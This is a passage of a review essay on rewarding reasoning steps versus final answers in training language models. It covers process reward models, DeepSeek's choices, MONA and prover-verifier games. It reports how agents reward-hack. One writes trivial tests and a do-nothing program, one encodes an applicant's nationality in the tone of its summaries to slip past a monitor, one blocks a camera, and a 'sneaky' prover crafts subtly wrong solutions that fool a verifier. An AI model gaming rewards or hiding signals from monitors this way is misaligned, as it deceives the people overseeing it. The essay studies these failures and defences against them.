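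Something other than the step labels may explain that difference. The outcome model chose among complete solutions, while the process model chose each next step from 96 candidates. In early tests, choosing step by step at the end of training was 1–2 points worse than choosing whole solutions. The process model was also trained on only 1,560 annotated solutions.

Sounder steps did help when the system could decline to answer. When the imitation model with the process reward model skipped the 30% of questions on which the reward model was least confident, its error rate fell from 14.1% to 2.7%, about a fivefold reduction. The reduction was threefold for the model that had learned from its own right answers. A reward model's confidence is probably more reliable when the steps it scores are sound.

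### Picking one solution out of 1,860

Lightman and colleagues, at OpenAI, repeated the comparison with many more labels and harder problems, using versions of GPT-4 and the MATH dataset of competition problems. Human labellers marked each step as positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first negative one. The dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The researchers mostly chose wrong solutions that the current process reward model had rated highly, because each was certain to contain a mistake the model had missed. In smaller experiments, choosing solutions this way made each label about 2.6 times as useful.

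The main test used 500 problems, with 1,860 solutions to each. The process reward model picked a solution with the right answer for 78.2% of the problems. The outcome reward model managed about 72%, slightly better than a majority vote, and the gap between the two reward models widened as the number of solutions increased. One problem was to simplify tan 100° + 4 sin 100°. GPT-4 solved it about once in a thousand attempts, so perhaps two of the 1,860 solutions were right, and the process reward model picked a right one.

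On the easiest problems, the outcome reward model did slightly worse as the number of solutions rose, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the model scores highly. The process reward model stayed reliable. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, the process model chose the right answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the outcome model and 61.3% for majority voting.

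These results don't isolate the effect of step labels, because the two reward models were trained on different solutions. Lightman and colleagues therefore trained small reward models on identical solutions, using their large process reward model in place of human labellers. Step labels from the large model worked best at every amount of data, followed by whole-solution labels from the same model, then labels from checking the final answer. Answer checking therefore did worse partly because it accepted solutions that were right by luck, but knowing where a mistake occurred gave a further advantage. In the same experiment, a small amount of step supervision performed about as well as a large amount of outcome supervision, which may explain why Uesato and colleagues had found so little difference in final answers.

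Lightman and colleagues concluded that process supervision has a "negative alignment tax". Their evidence supports this for training reward models. The model that wrote the solutions wasn't trained with either scorer, and both scorers chose from the same solutions, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model reasons worse when it is trained to satisfy a step scorer. The 78.2% figure doesn't show that the chosen solutions had sound steps, because a program graded only their answers. It also excludes the cost of the human labels, which is part of the development tax.

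### Why answer-only rewards took over

The obvious next step was to train the writer on the step scores. DeepSeek tried process reward models early in the development of its R1 model but abandoned them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how research projects developed, lists the company's reasons. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a step and to judge whether an intermediate one is correct. The writer can also learn to exploit a trained scorer, which is known as reward hacking, and retraining the scorer to keep up adds another stage to the process.

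A grade-school solution has roughly one calculation per line, so the first two difficulties hardly arise. They are more serious for a model that looks for a bug by testing one wrong guess after another. A wrong guess may be a sensible step if the model learns from it. *DeepSeek-R1* gives a related reason for leaving the reasoning unconstrained: human solutions often omit the checking and second thoughts that help a model. Rewarded only for its answers, the model learned to write "wait" and go back over earlier work. A reward that multiplies step scores would discourage this, because a solution with a mistake that scores 0.05 can score no more than 0.05 overall, even if the model corrects the mistake.

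Experiments show how training on step scores can lead to reward hacking. In *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025), the process reward kept rising during training while the agent's success rate peaked and then fell. The process reward model had been trained on 10,000 attempts by an earlier version of the agent, and its scores became unreliable as the agent's behaviour moved away from those examples. *VeriGate* (2026) warns of the same danger when developers use process reward models as the main training signal.

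*Stop Summation* (2025) describes a model that learned to put its entire solution into one enormous step. The training method compared each step's reward with an average, which penalised solutions with more steps. As a simplified example, suppose two solutions each earn a total of 1.0 and the method subtracts 0.2 per step. A five-step solution ends up with 0 and a one-step solution with 0.8. The model therefore stopped showing the separate steps that the scorer was meant to check. Adding a reward for verifiably correct answers helped, but when the experimenters doubled the weight on step scores, training still collapsed after 365 updates.

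Answer-only training worked very well where a program could check the answer. DeepSeek-V3, a conventional model built on the same base as R1, solved 39.2% of the 2024 AIME problems in a single attempt, while the finished R1 solved 79.8%. Selection alone could not produce so large a gain in a weaker model, as a majority vote over 64 attempts raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-4o only from 9.3% to 13.4%. Bao, Ip and colleagues (2026) report in *SPRM* that language models are still trained mainly on outcome signals. They say this is partly because reliable step labels are hard to get, since human labels are expensive, estimates from repeated attempts need a lot of computation, and labels from other language models vary with the wording of the prompt.

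DeepSeek's reasons come from its own experience, not from a controlled comparison, and the success of answer-only rewards doesn't show how much a better step scorer could have added. R1's training also used more than answer rewards, including a small reward for keeping to one language. Still, DeepSeek's experience shows that a model can become much better at mathematics without anyone judging its steps, and that step scoring's advantage in selecting answers doesn't automatically carry over to training.

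### Step rewards in newer experiments

In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) found a large advantage for step rewards in a very small model, with half a billion parameters. They trained it on GSM8K and changed only the reward. The step reward was the share of the model's steps that matched a calculation in the dataset's worked solution, with a penalty for writing far too many steps. The answer reward was 1 for a right final answer and 0 otherwise. They measured accuracy on all 1,319 test problems and had the reasoning assessed for soundness on 45 of them.

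| Reward | Accuracy | Share of solutions with valid reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% |
| 90% steps, 10% answer | 61.1% | 60% |
| 50% steps, 50% answer | 57.4% | not reported |
| 10% steps, 90% answer | 49.3% | not reported |
| Answer only | 53.8% | 40% |

The ten-point lead over answer-only rewards fits the credit-assignment argument that step rewards help weak models most. However, the step reward also gave credit for right answers, because it rewarded matching the last calculation in a worked solution, which normally produces the answer.

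The step-only model had the highest accuracy but the least valid reasoning. Its solutions were too long and often contradicted themselves, apparently because each matching calculation earned credit whether or not the whole solution made sense. Palandye and colleagues conclude that process supervision substantially improves both accuracy and reasoning, but their own validity scores contradict the claim about reasoning. With 45 problems, 22% and 40% correspond to only 10 and 18 solutions, so the ranking is uncertain. Still, the result suggests that rewarding steps may not produce readable reasoning. The 90–10 mixture scored much higher on validity, and its accuracy was less than three points lower.

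Scorers trained on mathematics also transfer poorly to other work. Qiu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Scientific Process*, tested them on agents that analyse data by writing and running code. On a benchmark called DABStep, taking a majority vote among 16 attempts gave 38.0% accuracy. Having a mathematical process reward model with 72 billion parameters choose among the 16 gave 29.1%, which was lower than when it chose among 8.

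The scorers missed mistakes that raised no error message, as when an agent reported drawing a risk zone on a map but the map didn't show it. They also harshly penalised recoverable mistakes, such as guessing the name of a data column and learning from the error message that it didn't exist. Qiu and colleagues built a scorer with 4 billion parameters that can run code to check the agent's work and gives half marks for correctable errors. It reached 40.9% on the same test. Each check used about 21,000 tokens, roughly three times as many as a leading scorer that only reads the text.

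They then used the scorer to train an agent, with half the reward coming from the result and half from the average step score. If the scorer's judgment of the last step disagreed with the result, the result replaced that judgment. The agent scored 78.7% and 64.8% on two benchmarks of questions about data, outperforming an agent trained only on results. Under result-only training, the agent's outputs became less varied and its reward stopped rising after about 200 updates, whereas the mixed reward kept rising. The experiment therefore supports rewarding steps in addition to results, but it does not show how well step rewards would work on their own.

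### Learning to judge steps from answers

Human step labels may be less necessary than these comparisons suggest. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* trained a language model to examine solutions, label each step and give an overall verdict, but rewarded only the verdict. It used the ProcessBench test, which requires a model to find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none. The score combines accuracy on faulty and correct solutions. Training on 3,200 solutions raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score from 60.3 to 85.2. GPT-5.4 scored 79.4 without special training, and OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9.

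The same study compared the method with training on step labels, using another version of the 4-billion-parameter model. Training with labels estimated from repeated attempts gave 61.7, and training only on verdicts gave 77.7. This extends Uesato and colleagues' finding that a model can learn to recognise bad steps because doing so helps it predict the result. It also fits Jia and colleagues' theorem that, under certain conditions, results contain nearly as much information as step labels. The gains were smaller for agents' work, where average accuracy in finding the first error rose from 43.7% to 49.1%. A wrong step in such work may have little effect on the result, so the result reveals less about the step.

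This method trains a judge of solutions, and a good judge doesn't by itself make a model better at solving problems. But it could make process supervision much cheaper by replacing hundreds of thousands of human labels with a few thousand known results.

A step can be correct but contribute nothing to the solution, as when it restates the problem. Bao and colleagues try to reward contribution instead of correctness. They train a model to predict from the whole solution whether the answer is right, then divide the predicted value among the steps according to how much each one affects the prediction. This method also needs only answer labels, but on ProcessBench the resulting scorer came 1.9 points below GPT-4o, an older general model.

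### Whether the text reveals which steps matter

In *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) tested whether a reader can tell which steps contributed to the answer. They used small open models from the Qwen3 family and mathematics problems from grade-school level to AIME. From every point in a solution, they had the model finish the problem 50 times and recorded how often it reached its original answer. They called a step consequential if it changed that probability by more than 10 percentage points after allowing for sampling noise.

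In one geometry solution, two remarks that look equally important on the page had different effects on the model's chance of reaching its final answer. The model first wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup and decided to check again, which had no effect. Later it wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A and found a wrong sign there, and its chance rose from about 52% to 94%.

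Only 1.8% of steps in the main test set were consequential, and language models asked to find them did poorly. Du and colleagues then trained critics for the task. In solutions with wrong answers, 55–60% of the steps that the critics ranked in the top 0.5% were consequential, which was about as many as the measurement noise allowed. In solutions with right answers, the figure was only 8–16%, although up to 72% was achievable. Larger critics were hardly better than small ones.

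The success on wrong answers may be partly superficial, because the models often settled on a wrong answer in the same step that stated it, and such a step is easy to spot. The failure on right answers matters more for training, because those solutions contain the steps a developer would most like to reinforce.

This is consistent with the high scores on ProcessBench. A judge can often identify a wrong step, but whether a correct step matters also depends on what the model would have done otherwise. Du and colleagues describe a model that evaluates a logical expression and would reach the right answer from any point in its reasoning. Each calculation is logically necessary, but none changes the model's chance of success, so none is consequential by their measure.

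A process reward model that reads only the text can therefore catch errors more easily than it can assign credit. Having the solver complete the solution repeatedly from each step measures credit directly, but at 50 completions per step, a 100-step solution requires 5,000 completions. The evidence comes mainly from a 1.7-billion-parameter model without its extended reasoning mode, so process reward models that judge larger reasoning models might do better or worse.

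### Proofs, where a right answer is not enough

Answer-only rewards don't work for proofs, because the statement to be proved is already known and the task is to give a rigorous argument for it. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) found in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models trained on final answers still often wrote invalid proofs and accepted proofs with obvious flaws. DeepSeek therefore trained a scorer for proofs, although it had avoided trained scorers for R1's mathematics.

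In one experiment, a model wrote proofs for 17,503 competition problems, and mathematicians scored a sample of them. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors or omissions got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one got 0. A language model, called the verifier, then learned to list the flaws in a proof and predict its score. If the mathematicians' score was *s* and the verifier predicted *s*′, the verifier earned a reward of 1 − |*s*′ − *s*|, provided it kept to the required format. The verifier gave each proof a single score and didn't reward individual steps.

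Under this reward, a verifier could earn credit for correctly scoring a bad proof as 0 even if it invented the faults it listed. Shao and colleagues added a "meta-verifier", a model trained to check whether the listed faults exist and justify the score. Including its judgment in the reward raised the average quality of the verifier's analyses, as rated by the meta-verifier itself, from 0.85 to 0.96. The accuracy of the predicted scores stayed the same.

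The model that writes proofs also had to assess its own work. Provided it followed the format, its reward was

*R* = 0.76 × *s* + 0.24 × (1 − |*s*′ − *s*|) × *m*,

where *s* is the verifier's score for the proof, *s*′ is the score the writer gives itself, and *m* is the quality of its self-assessment. A writer that calls a worthless proof perfect gets 0, but one that accurately explains why the proof fails can get 0.24. For a proof worth 0.5, an honest assessment can earn 0.62, while a claim of perfection earns at most 0.50. Only a rigorous proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. The writer therefore does best by finding and repairing faults before it finishes.

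DeepSeek had rejected process reward models partly because they need retraining, but here it retrained the verifier in every round, because the writer's errors became harder to find as the writer improved. To label new proofs, Shao and colleagues ran the verifier many times on each one and had the meta-verifier confirm any faults it reported. This procedure replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds, and in spot checks its labels agreed well with those of experts.

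The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. On the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, it solved four and earned partial credit on another. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the top human score was 90. Human experts graded these proofs. In a separate test on 91 easier problems, the model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its own verifier graded the proofs, so the results may be biased towards proofs written to pass that verifier.

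Rigour was part of the task here, so rewarding it could improve performance directly. The reward applied to the finished proof and the self-assessment. This corresponds to the mildest form of the readability requirement, under which an answer must come with a solution others can check. Shao and colleagues did not compare the model with an otherwise identical one trained with the same amount of computation but rewarded only for its answers, so we don't know how much the verifier helped. The competition results also took a great deal of computation. For each problem, the model began with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each, a total of 4,096 analyses before the first revision. It could then revise its best proofs for up to 16 rounds.

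## Agents rewarded for approved steps instead of results

The strictest requirement is that developers reward only the steps a supervisor approves, never the result. Most research on this requirement concerns agents, models that act over many steps, such as by running code or using websites. An agent's early actions can change how its later work is scored, so an agent rewarded for results has more ways to cheat than a model solving a mathematics problem.

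### The case for supervising process

Stuhlmüller and Byun made an early case for this approach in Ought's *The spectrum* (2022). Ought, their research organisation, was studying how AI could help with work such as scientific literature reviews. They call a system process-based if people trust it because they understand what each part does and how the parts fit together, not because it has done well on similar tasks before. For example, engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and how they fit together.

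Designers build such a system by splitting a long task into short ones that make sense separately, then training a model on each with human demonstrations or ratings. If the question is whether iron supplements would help a particular person, one model could search for studies, another could check whether each was a randomised trial on similar people, and another could summarise the studies that passed. Each model learns to do its own task well from those demonstrations or ratings, not from whether the supplements worked.

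Stuhlmüller and Byun thought process-based systems could compete with systems rewarded for results, because the results of many important tasks are expensive or impossible to collect. For example, developers can't train a model to make thirty-year forecasts by waiting thirty years for each reward. For such tasks, the realistic alternative to a process-based system may be no system, or one trained on a short-term substitute for the result.

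Ought conceded that where results are easy to measure, training the whole system on them can almost always do better on any single metric. Networks trained end to end replaced early vision and language systems built from separately designed parts, and Ought knew of no way to make the older kind competitive on standard benchmarks. If that history is a guide, rewarding only approved steps will reduce performance most where results are available quickly and reliably.

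### How MONA changes the training objective

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind turned the idea into a training method in *MONA*, which stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". *Thoughts on process-based supervision* treats that phrase as another name for the idea that Ought described, which it traces mainly to the researcher Paul Christiano.

Scoring each step is not enough by itself, because ordinary reinforcement learning still credits an action with everything that follows it. At step *t*, it favours the action with the highest expected value of

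*r*ₜ + γ*r*ₜ₊₁ + γ²*r*ₜ₊₂ + … (until the task ends),

where *r*ₜ is the reward at step *t* and γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. MONA favours the action with the highest value of

*r*ₜ + *approval*ₜ,

where *approval*ₜ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer makes this estimate without seeing what the action actually leads to. The agent can still learn long plans, but all the foresight in them has to come from the overseer. MONA is slightly looser than a ban on rewarding results, since a result can reward the action that directly produces it. It can't reward the actions that prepared the way.

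Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. The program earns up to 1 point for passing the tests. Thorough tests earn 0.10, and the program passes 70% of them, for a total of 0.80. Trivial tests earn only 0.08, but any program can pass them, for a total of 1.08. With γ = 1, ordinary training reinforces the trivial tests. MONA compares only the rewards for the tests themselves, 0.10 and 0.08, and reinforces the thorough ones.

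Farquhar and colleagues call the trivial-test strategy multi-step reward hacking, because it earns reward only if the agent carries out at least two steps that are useless on their own. MONA removes the incentive to learn this strategy even if the overseer doesn't recognise the trick, as long as the overseer rates trivial tests slightly lower than the alternative. Filan (2025), in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, asked what would happen if both kinds of test earned the same approval. Lindner, one of MONA's inventors, replied that training would then favour neither kind, and the model's initial habits would determine which it used.

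MONA doesn't prevent cheating within a single step. The agent could still write a program that recognises each test and returns the expected output.

### Three environments built to be gamed

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments where cheating increases reward. In the two that used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions.

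In one environment, similar to the example above, the agent wrote ten tests for a programming problem, and another model scored them for validity and correctness but not coverage. The agent then wrote a program and earned reward for the share of its own tests that the program passed, minus a small penalty for length. Gemini was already good at such problems, so the researchers prompted it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement during training.

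After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent had learned to cheat. When asked for a program that sorts a list, it wrote ten identical tests that used an already sorted list, and a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function. Over ten runs of each method, the ordinary agent earned more measured reward, but the MONA agent did better on high-quality tests that neither agent saw in training.

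In the loan environment, the agent summarised an application and then accepted or rejected it from the summary alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. A right decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1 point. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the "right" decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. The best possible average score without using nationality was therefore 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

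The ordinary agent scored nearly 1.0, and the monitor barely penalised it. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. It described a Welsh applicant favourably and an English applicant with identical finances as having "very little disposable income". When the experimenters switched the nationality on an application, the agent's performance fell sharply. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and switching nationality made no difference.

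This result matters for readable reasoning because every summary was in plain English and a reader would have found nothing wrong with it. The penalty for mentioning nationality does not explain why the information was hidden. In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues accidentally rewarded such mentions, and the ordinary agent still encoded nationality in its tone. They suspect the model already tended not to mention it.

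The third environment was a small grid in which an agent pushed boxes into a hole. Each box earned a point, and a camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. The designers wanted the agent to push in one box, but it could cheat by blocking the camera and pushing in two. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, used the released results to calculate how often each agent cheated. The ordinary agent cheated in 91.5% of games and did the intended task in 7.7%. The MONA agent, guided by approval from an ideal overseer, never cheated and did the intended task in 99.9%. These rates work out to about 1.9 points a game for the ordinary agent and 1.0 for the MONA agent, ignoring a small penalty for each move.

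| Environment | Measured reward, ordinary | Measured reward, MONA | Intended performance, ordinary | Intended performance, MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and code | Higher | Lower | Worse on separate tests | Better on separate tests |
| Loans | Nearly 1.0 | About 0.4 | Decisions depend on nationality | About the best possible without nationality |
| Camera | About 1.9 | About 1.0 | 7.7% of games | 99.9% of games |

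In every environment, MONA agents earn much less measured reward than agents rewarded for results, but they do better at the intended task. In the loan and camera environments, they would perform almost as well as an agent trained with a reward that perfectly matched the designers' wishes, because they already did about as well as the intended rules allowed.

These environments can't show how much MONA would reduce performance on ordinary work. Farquhar and colleagues designed them so that the highest-scoring strategy was a cheat, and none contained a good strategy that the overseer would undervalue.

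### How good the overseer has to be

Two theorems in the paper describe what MONA can achieve in principle. If the approval for each action equals the reward that an optimal agent could expect to collect afterwards, MONA finds an optimal strategy. If the approval equals the reward that a particular expert would collect by taking over after that action, MONA does at least as well as the expert, because the agent can always make the expert's choice and sometimes another action scores higher.

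MONA can therefore outperform an agent that only imitates the expert, but the theorem doesn't establish by how much. Both results also assume perfect training and exact numbers from the overseer. Real overseers make mistakes, so Farquhar and colleagues added random errors to the approval in the camera environment. They also relaxed the rule to let rewards from several future steps count.

Looking one step ahead was enough when approval was accurate. When approval was very noisy, a one-step agent often failed, and a longer horizon made up for the overseer's errors. But the agent began to cheat once the horizon was long enough to cover both blocking the camera and pushing in the second box. Lindner told Filan that a horizon of roughly 5 to 15 steps, out of a maximum of 50, worked with noisy approval. A developer would seldom know where that safe range ended. Random errors are also fairly harmless,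 as Lindner acknowledged, because they don't consistently favour a bad strategy.

Collecting approval takes a lot of work, partly because MONA doesn't allow a program to estimate a step's score by having a model finish the task. When Farquhar and colleagues scored loan summaries that way, using a fixed copy of the model to make the final decision, the agent again learned to cheat by writing summaries whose tone swayed the copy. Approval has to come from people or models that judge a step in advance, which adds to the work of development. Lindner noted that MONA might save some training because its agents sometimes found good first steps sooner and so learned from fewer attempts.

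### Move 37

Farquhar and colleagues use a move from AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol to illustrate what MONA might give up. No strong human player would have chosen move 37 of the second game. It looked like a blunder, and top players understood only later how good it was. An overseer who couldn't foresee the move's value would not have approved it, so training on approval would not have rewarded an agent for playing it.

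Filan, who follows computer Go closely, thinks the example is weaker than it looks. Lee was away from the board when AlphaGo played the move, and when he returned he thought about it for a long time instead of dismissing it. The commentators found it unusual but seemed to grasp some of its purpose. A strong amateur would probably have rated it poorly, but Filan thinks a top professional of the time might have rated it highly.

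That isn't quite enough for MONA to reinforce the move. The overseer must rate it above the conventional alternatives, and Filan says the experts were not convinced it was the best move. Filan's harder cases are openings where a computer's move looks wrong until someone plays out the next ten moves. An overseer could learn to approve such moves by looking ahead, which takes time but is far less work than playing out a game of about 200 moves.

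An overseer can also get help judging a step. Lindner suggested that a panel of experts could debate a surprising move before rating it. One commenter on *MONA: Managed Myopia with Approval Feedback* (Farquhar, Lindner and Shah, 2025) proposed that AI debaters argue over which of two steps is better until a human rater is persuaded. The rater would choose several steps they can follow over a single leap they can't, even if the leap is correct. The agent would need more computation, but it would lose only the leaps that nobody can break into smaller steps.

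An overseer can also learn from past results. Experts who had studied move 37 after the game would be more likely to approve a similar move, even if they couldn't fully explain why it works. But an agent trained on millions of games may pick up patterns too complicated for the overseer to notice.

MONA's protection also weakens when the overseer learns from the agent's results. A loan supervisor might start approving gloomy summaries after noticing that they tend to precede "correct" rejections, which would bring back the hidden use of nationality. Farquhar and colleagues give a similar warning about prediction markets, in which traders bet on how well a plan will turn out. The traders might spot the hidden signal and correctly forecast a high reward, and the overseer would then approve the summary without knowing why it worked. Better forecasts recover some of the performance that MONA gives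 up, but they can also allow the cheating to return.

Developers have no reason to use MONA for Go itself, because the rules define winning exactly. The objection matters for work such as research, where success is hard to define and an unfamiliar plan may be either brilliant or a way of gaming the score. Lindner is optimistic about such work because he often recognises excellent research proposals that he could not have thought of himself. Filan proposed a direct test of how far an agent trained on approval can surpass its overseer, which would involve training a Go program on a strong amateur's judgments and measuring how much better than the amateur it became.

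### What follow-up work has measured

In early 2025 Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems available at the time, because they thought developers could usually detect and fix those systems' cheating. Most of the team then moved on to other projects, though they said they would like to see tests on tasks not chosen for being easy to game. Shah, another of MONA's inventors, expected this training to make a computer-using agent somewhat inefficient but not useless. For example, an inattentive overseer might approve a click on a restaurant's menu instead of its booking page, but would then approve going back. Shah declined to predict how such an agent would compare with one trained on results.

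Heath is one of the few to have measured the loss in performance. In the camera environment, he replaced the ideal overseer with two simple learned models, one estimating the chance of intended behaviour and the other the chance of cheating. Approval was the difference between the two estimates. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did the intended task only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under ideal approval.

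The 88-point gap probably overstates the cost of an imperfect overseer. Heath's best run had 1,536 training steps, while the original experiments had about a million, and he ran most settings only once. He also points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to cheat, so the run is weak evidence of safety too. One of the two models had to learn what cheating looks like, but MONA is meant for overseers who can't recognise it.

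Something close to MONA is already common for single replies. Developers train chatbots on people's ratings of individual responses, which Lindner regards as essentially one-step MONA. For longer tasks, however, *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (2026) describes many training methods that reward an agent's whole attempt by its result. Some also reward individual steps, but often calculate those rewards from the results, which MONA forbids.

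*Klear-AgentForge* (2025) rewards agents for single steps as well as completed tasks, because too few attempts succeed for results alone to provide much guidance. A step is rewarded only if the agent's tool call exactly matches a reference answer, including every parameter. Like MONA's approval, this reward doesn't depend on what happens later. But the agent gets no step reward for a call that is better than the reference, so it can learn to improve on the reference only from the rewards for results.

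## Training models to write solutions that a weaker checker can verify

A prover-verifier game needs only a checker that can read a finished solution, whereas MONA needs an overseer who can judge each step before seeing its results. A small language model, the verifier, scores how likely a solution is to be right, and training rewards a larger model, the prover, for correct solutions that the verifier accepts. The verifier is too weak to solve the problems reliably, so the prover has to explain its work well enough for the verifier to accept it. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI used such a game in the experiment that first measured a legibility tax.

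The researchers wanted to know whether text that a small model can check is also easier for people to check. If it is, developers could train for legibility without paying people to read every solution. They could also vary the gap in ability between writer and checker, which is hard with human checkers.

### What training for correctness alone did to solutions

The prover was a GPT-4-family model that had been lightly trained on mathematics, including human-written derivations. It worked on problems from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school math word problems, and on 100,000 similar problems that ChatGPT generated.

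In the baseline, a program rewarded the prover only for correct final answers. Accuracy rose, but the prover began to solve each problem several ways within one solution. Later its text became largely unintelligible, even when the answer was correct. After about 8,000 training steps, accuracy dropped sharply because the solutions had reached the maximum length.

To measure the effect on readers, Kirchner and colleagues gave 75 contractors 45 seconds per solution to decide whether it was correct, without a calculator or scratch paper. Each contractor saw equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions, so guessing would have been right half the time. The researchers collected 15,983 judgments and excluded four contractors who did no better than chance.

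The contractors judged the starting model's solutions reliably, but they were slower and less accurate on solutions from later in the correctness-only training. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) reports that they made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimised solutions. The decline was largest on problems that the prover often got wrong, where a reader most needs to catch mistakes. However, the time limit makes it hard to separate the effects of clarity and length, since a long solution takes longer to read even if every line is clear.

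### The rules of the game

Computer scientists have long studied interactive proofs, in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker verifier that a claim is true. Anil and colleagues turned the idea into a game between neural networks in 2021. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) combined several such games into one framework.

Kirchner and colleagues want the game to produce completeness and soundness, their two conditions for checkability. The verifier scores each solution from 0 to 1. Completeness requires the prover's solutions to all be correct and score 1, and soundness requires any wrong solution to score 0.

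The verifier needs an adversary in training to be sound, because a verifier trained only on honest attempts might learn to accept any solution that looks tidy. The game therefore includes a "sneaky" prover that tries to get wrong solutions accepted.

Kirchner and colleagues prove that completeness and soundness hold exactly when the game is in an equilibrium where the verifier chooses its scoring rule first, knowing that the provers will respond as well as they can, and neither side can then gain by changing. If a wrong solution could score above zero, the sneaky prover would find it, and the verifier would have done better with another rule. The proof assumes that a prover can be any function from problems to solutions. Real networks are more limited, and training may not reach the equilibrium, so the theorem describes a goal for training but doesn't guarantee the result.

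### How a round of training works

Each round begins by training the verifier to score correct solutions above incorrect ones for the same problem. In the first round, all the solutions come from the starting model. Later rounds add solutions from earlier provers, so each new verifier also trains on solutions that fooled previous verifiers.

The verifier then stays fixed while the prover trains on a separate half of the problems. The prover is a single network prompted to be either helpful or sneaky. It earns reward for convincing solutions, which must be correct in the helpful role and incorrect in the sneaky role.

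The reward that worked best is based on the difference between an attempt's verifier score and the average score for a batch of attempts at the same problem in the same role. An attempt that scores above average gets the difference as its reward if its correctness fits the role, and the negative of the difference if it doesn't. Any other attempt gets −1. The table shows four attempts in the helpful role, with invented scores that average 0.5.

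| Verifier's score | Score minus average | Final answer | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | +1.5 | right | +1.5 |
| 1.0 | +0.5 | wrong | −0.5 |
| 0.0 | −0.5 | right | −1 |
| −1.0 | −1.5 | wrong | −1 |

A right answer that the checker scores 0.0 gets a lower reward than a wrong answer that it scores 1.0. Kirchner and colleagues chose to put convincingness ahead of correctness in such cases because it made training work better. This choice probably accounts for some of the game's loss of accuracy.

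Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, giving the verifier's score for a right answer and a fixed penalty for a wrong one. Under this reward, the verifier didn't become steadily harder to fool. The helpful and sneaky provers wrote in visibly different styles, and the researchers suspect that the verifier learned to recognise the style instead of the errors. They didn't show these solutions to people, so nobody knows whether this reward would have given a better balance of accuracy and legibility.

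A round ended when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions scored as well as the helpful prover's right ones. Both models then returned to their original weights, and only the verifier's training data carried over. The helpful prover's improvement from round to round therefore came from training against a better verifier, which also allowed longer training.

The sneaky prover's mistakes became subtler. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. In an early round, the prover's solution correctly gave Shawna's age as 9 but then stated that 5 × 9 = 36. Two rounds later, another solution gave her age as 3 × 5 = 15 and her father's as 5 × 15 = 75. The arithmetic is correct, so a reader has to check the problem to see that the solution multiplied Aliya's age by five instead of three.

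Kirchner and colleagues also tested the verifiers against new provers trained only to fool them. After the first round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps against a verifier trained with a hundredth of the prover's computation. A verifier trained with a thousandth of the prover's computation remained vulnerable to two of the three kinds of attack until round 4.

### The size of the tax

By the end of training, contractors judged the helpful prover's solutions as accurately as the starting model's. The helpful prover solved many more problems than the starting model, but fewer than the baseline trained only for correctness. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the helpful prover's accuracy at 60% and the baseline's at 80%, a legibility tax of 20 percentage points. OpenAI reports that the game achieved half the accuracy gain of correctness-only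 training, which would put the starting model at about 40%.

The helpful prover was still improving in later rounds, so more rounds might have narrowed the gap. Kirchner and colleagues didn't measure how much extra computation the legible prover would have needed to match the baseline.

The 20-point drop in accuracy also includes losses caused by the game rather than by legibility. The helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, possibly because it shared a network with the sneaky prover, which was learning to give wrong answers. Separate networks might have made the drop smaller.

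### How weak the checker should be

Kirchner and colleagues repeated the training with verifiers of different sizes, which they compared by the computation used in initial training.

| Verifier's computation relative to the prover's | Result |
|---|---|
| 1/10,000 | Unstable training, inaccurate provers, poor legibility |
| About 1/1,000 to 1/60 | Much the same pattern of training throughout the range |
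| Equal | Accurate provers, poor legibility, and a verifier that didn't become harder to fool |

With the smallest verifier, one solution to the problem about Shawna's father contained repeated promises to introduce "useful notations", stated that 3 × 5 = 190 and concluded that someone had paid 385 dollars. A verifier this weak may be unable to check the work at all, so the prover would gain nothing by writing clearly.

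Kirchner and colleagues suggest that training with the equal-sized verifier failed because the sneaky prover could predict the verifier's mistakes too easily. The verifier may also have followed solutions that people couldn't, so the prover had no need to write for a weaker reader. Both explanations are guesses, and poor settings could have caused the failures at either extreme. But the results suggest that how much accuracy a model loses, and how much legibility it gains, depend on the verifier.

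### How far the result can be trusted

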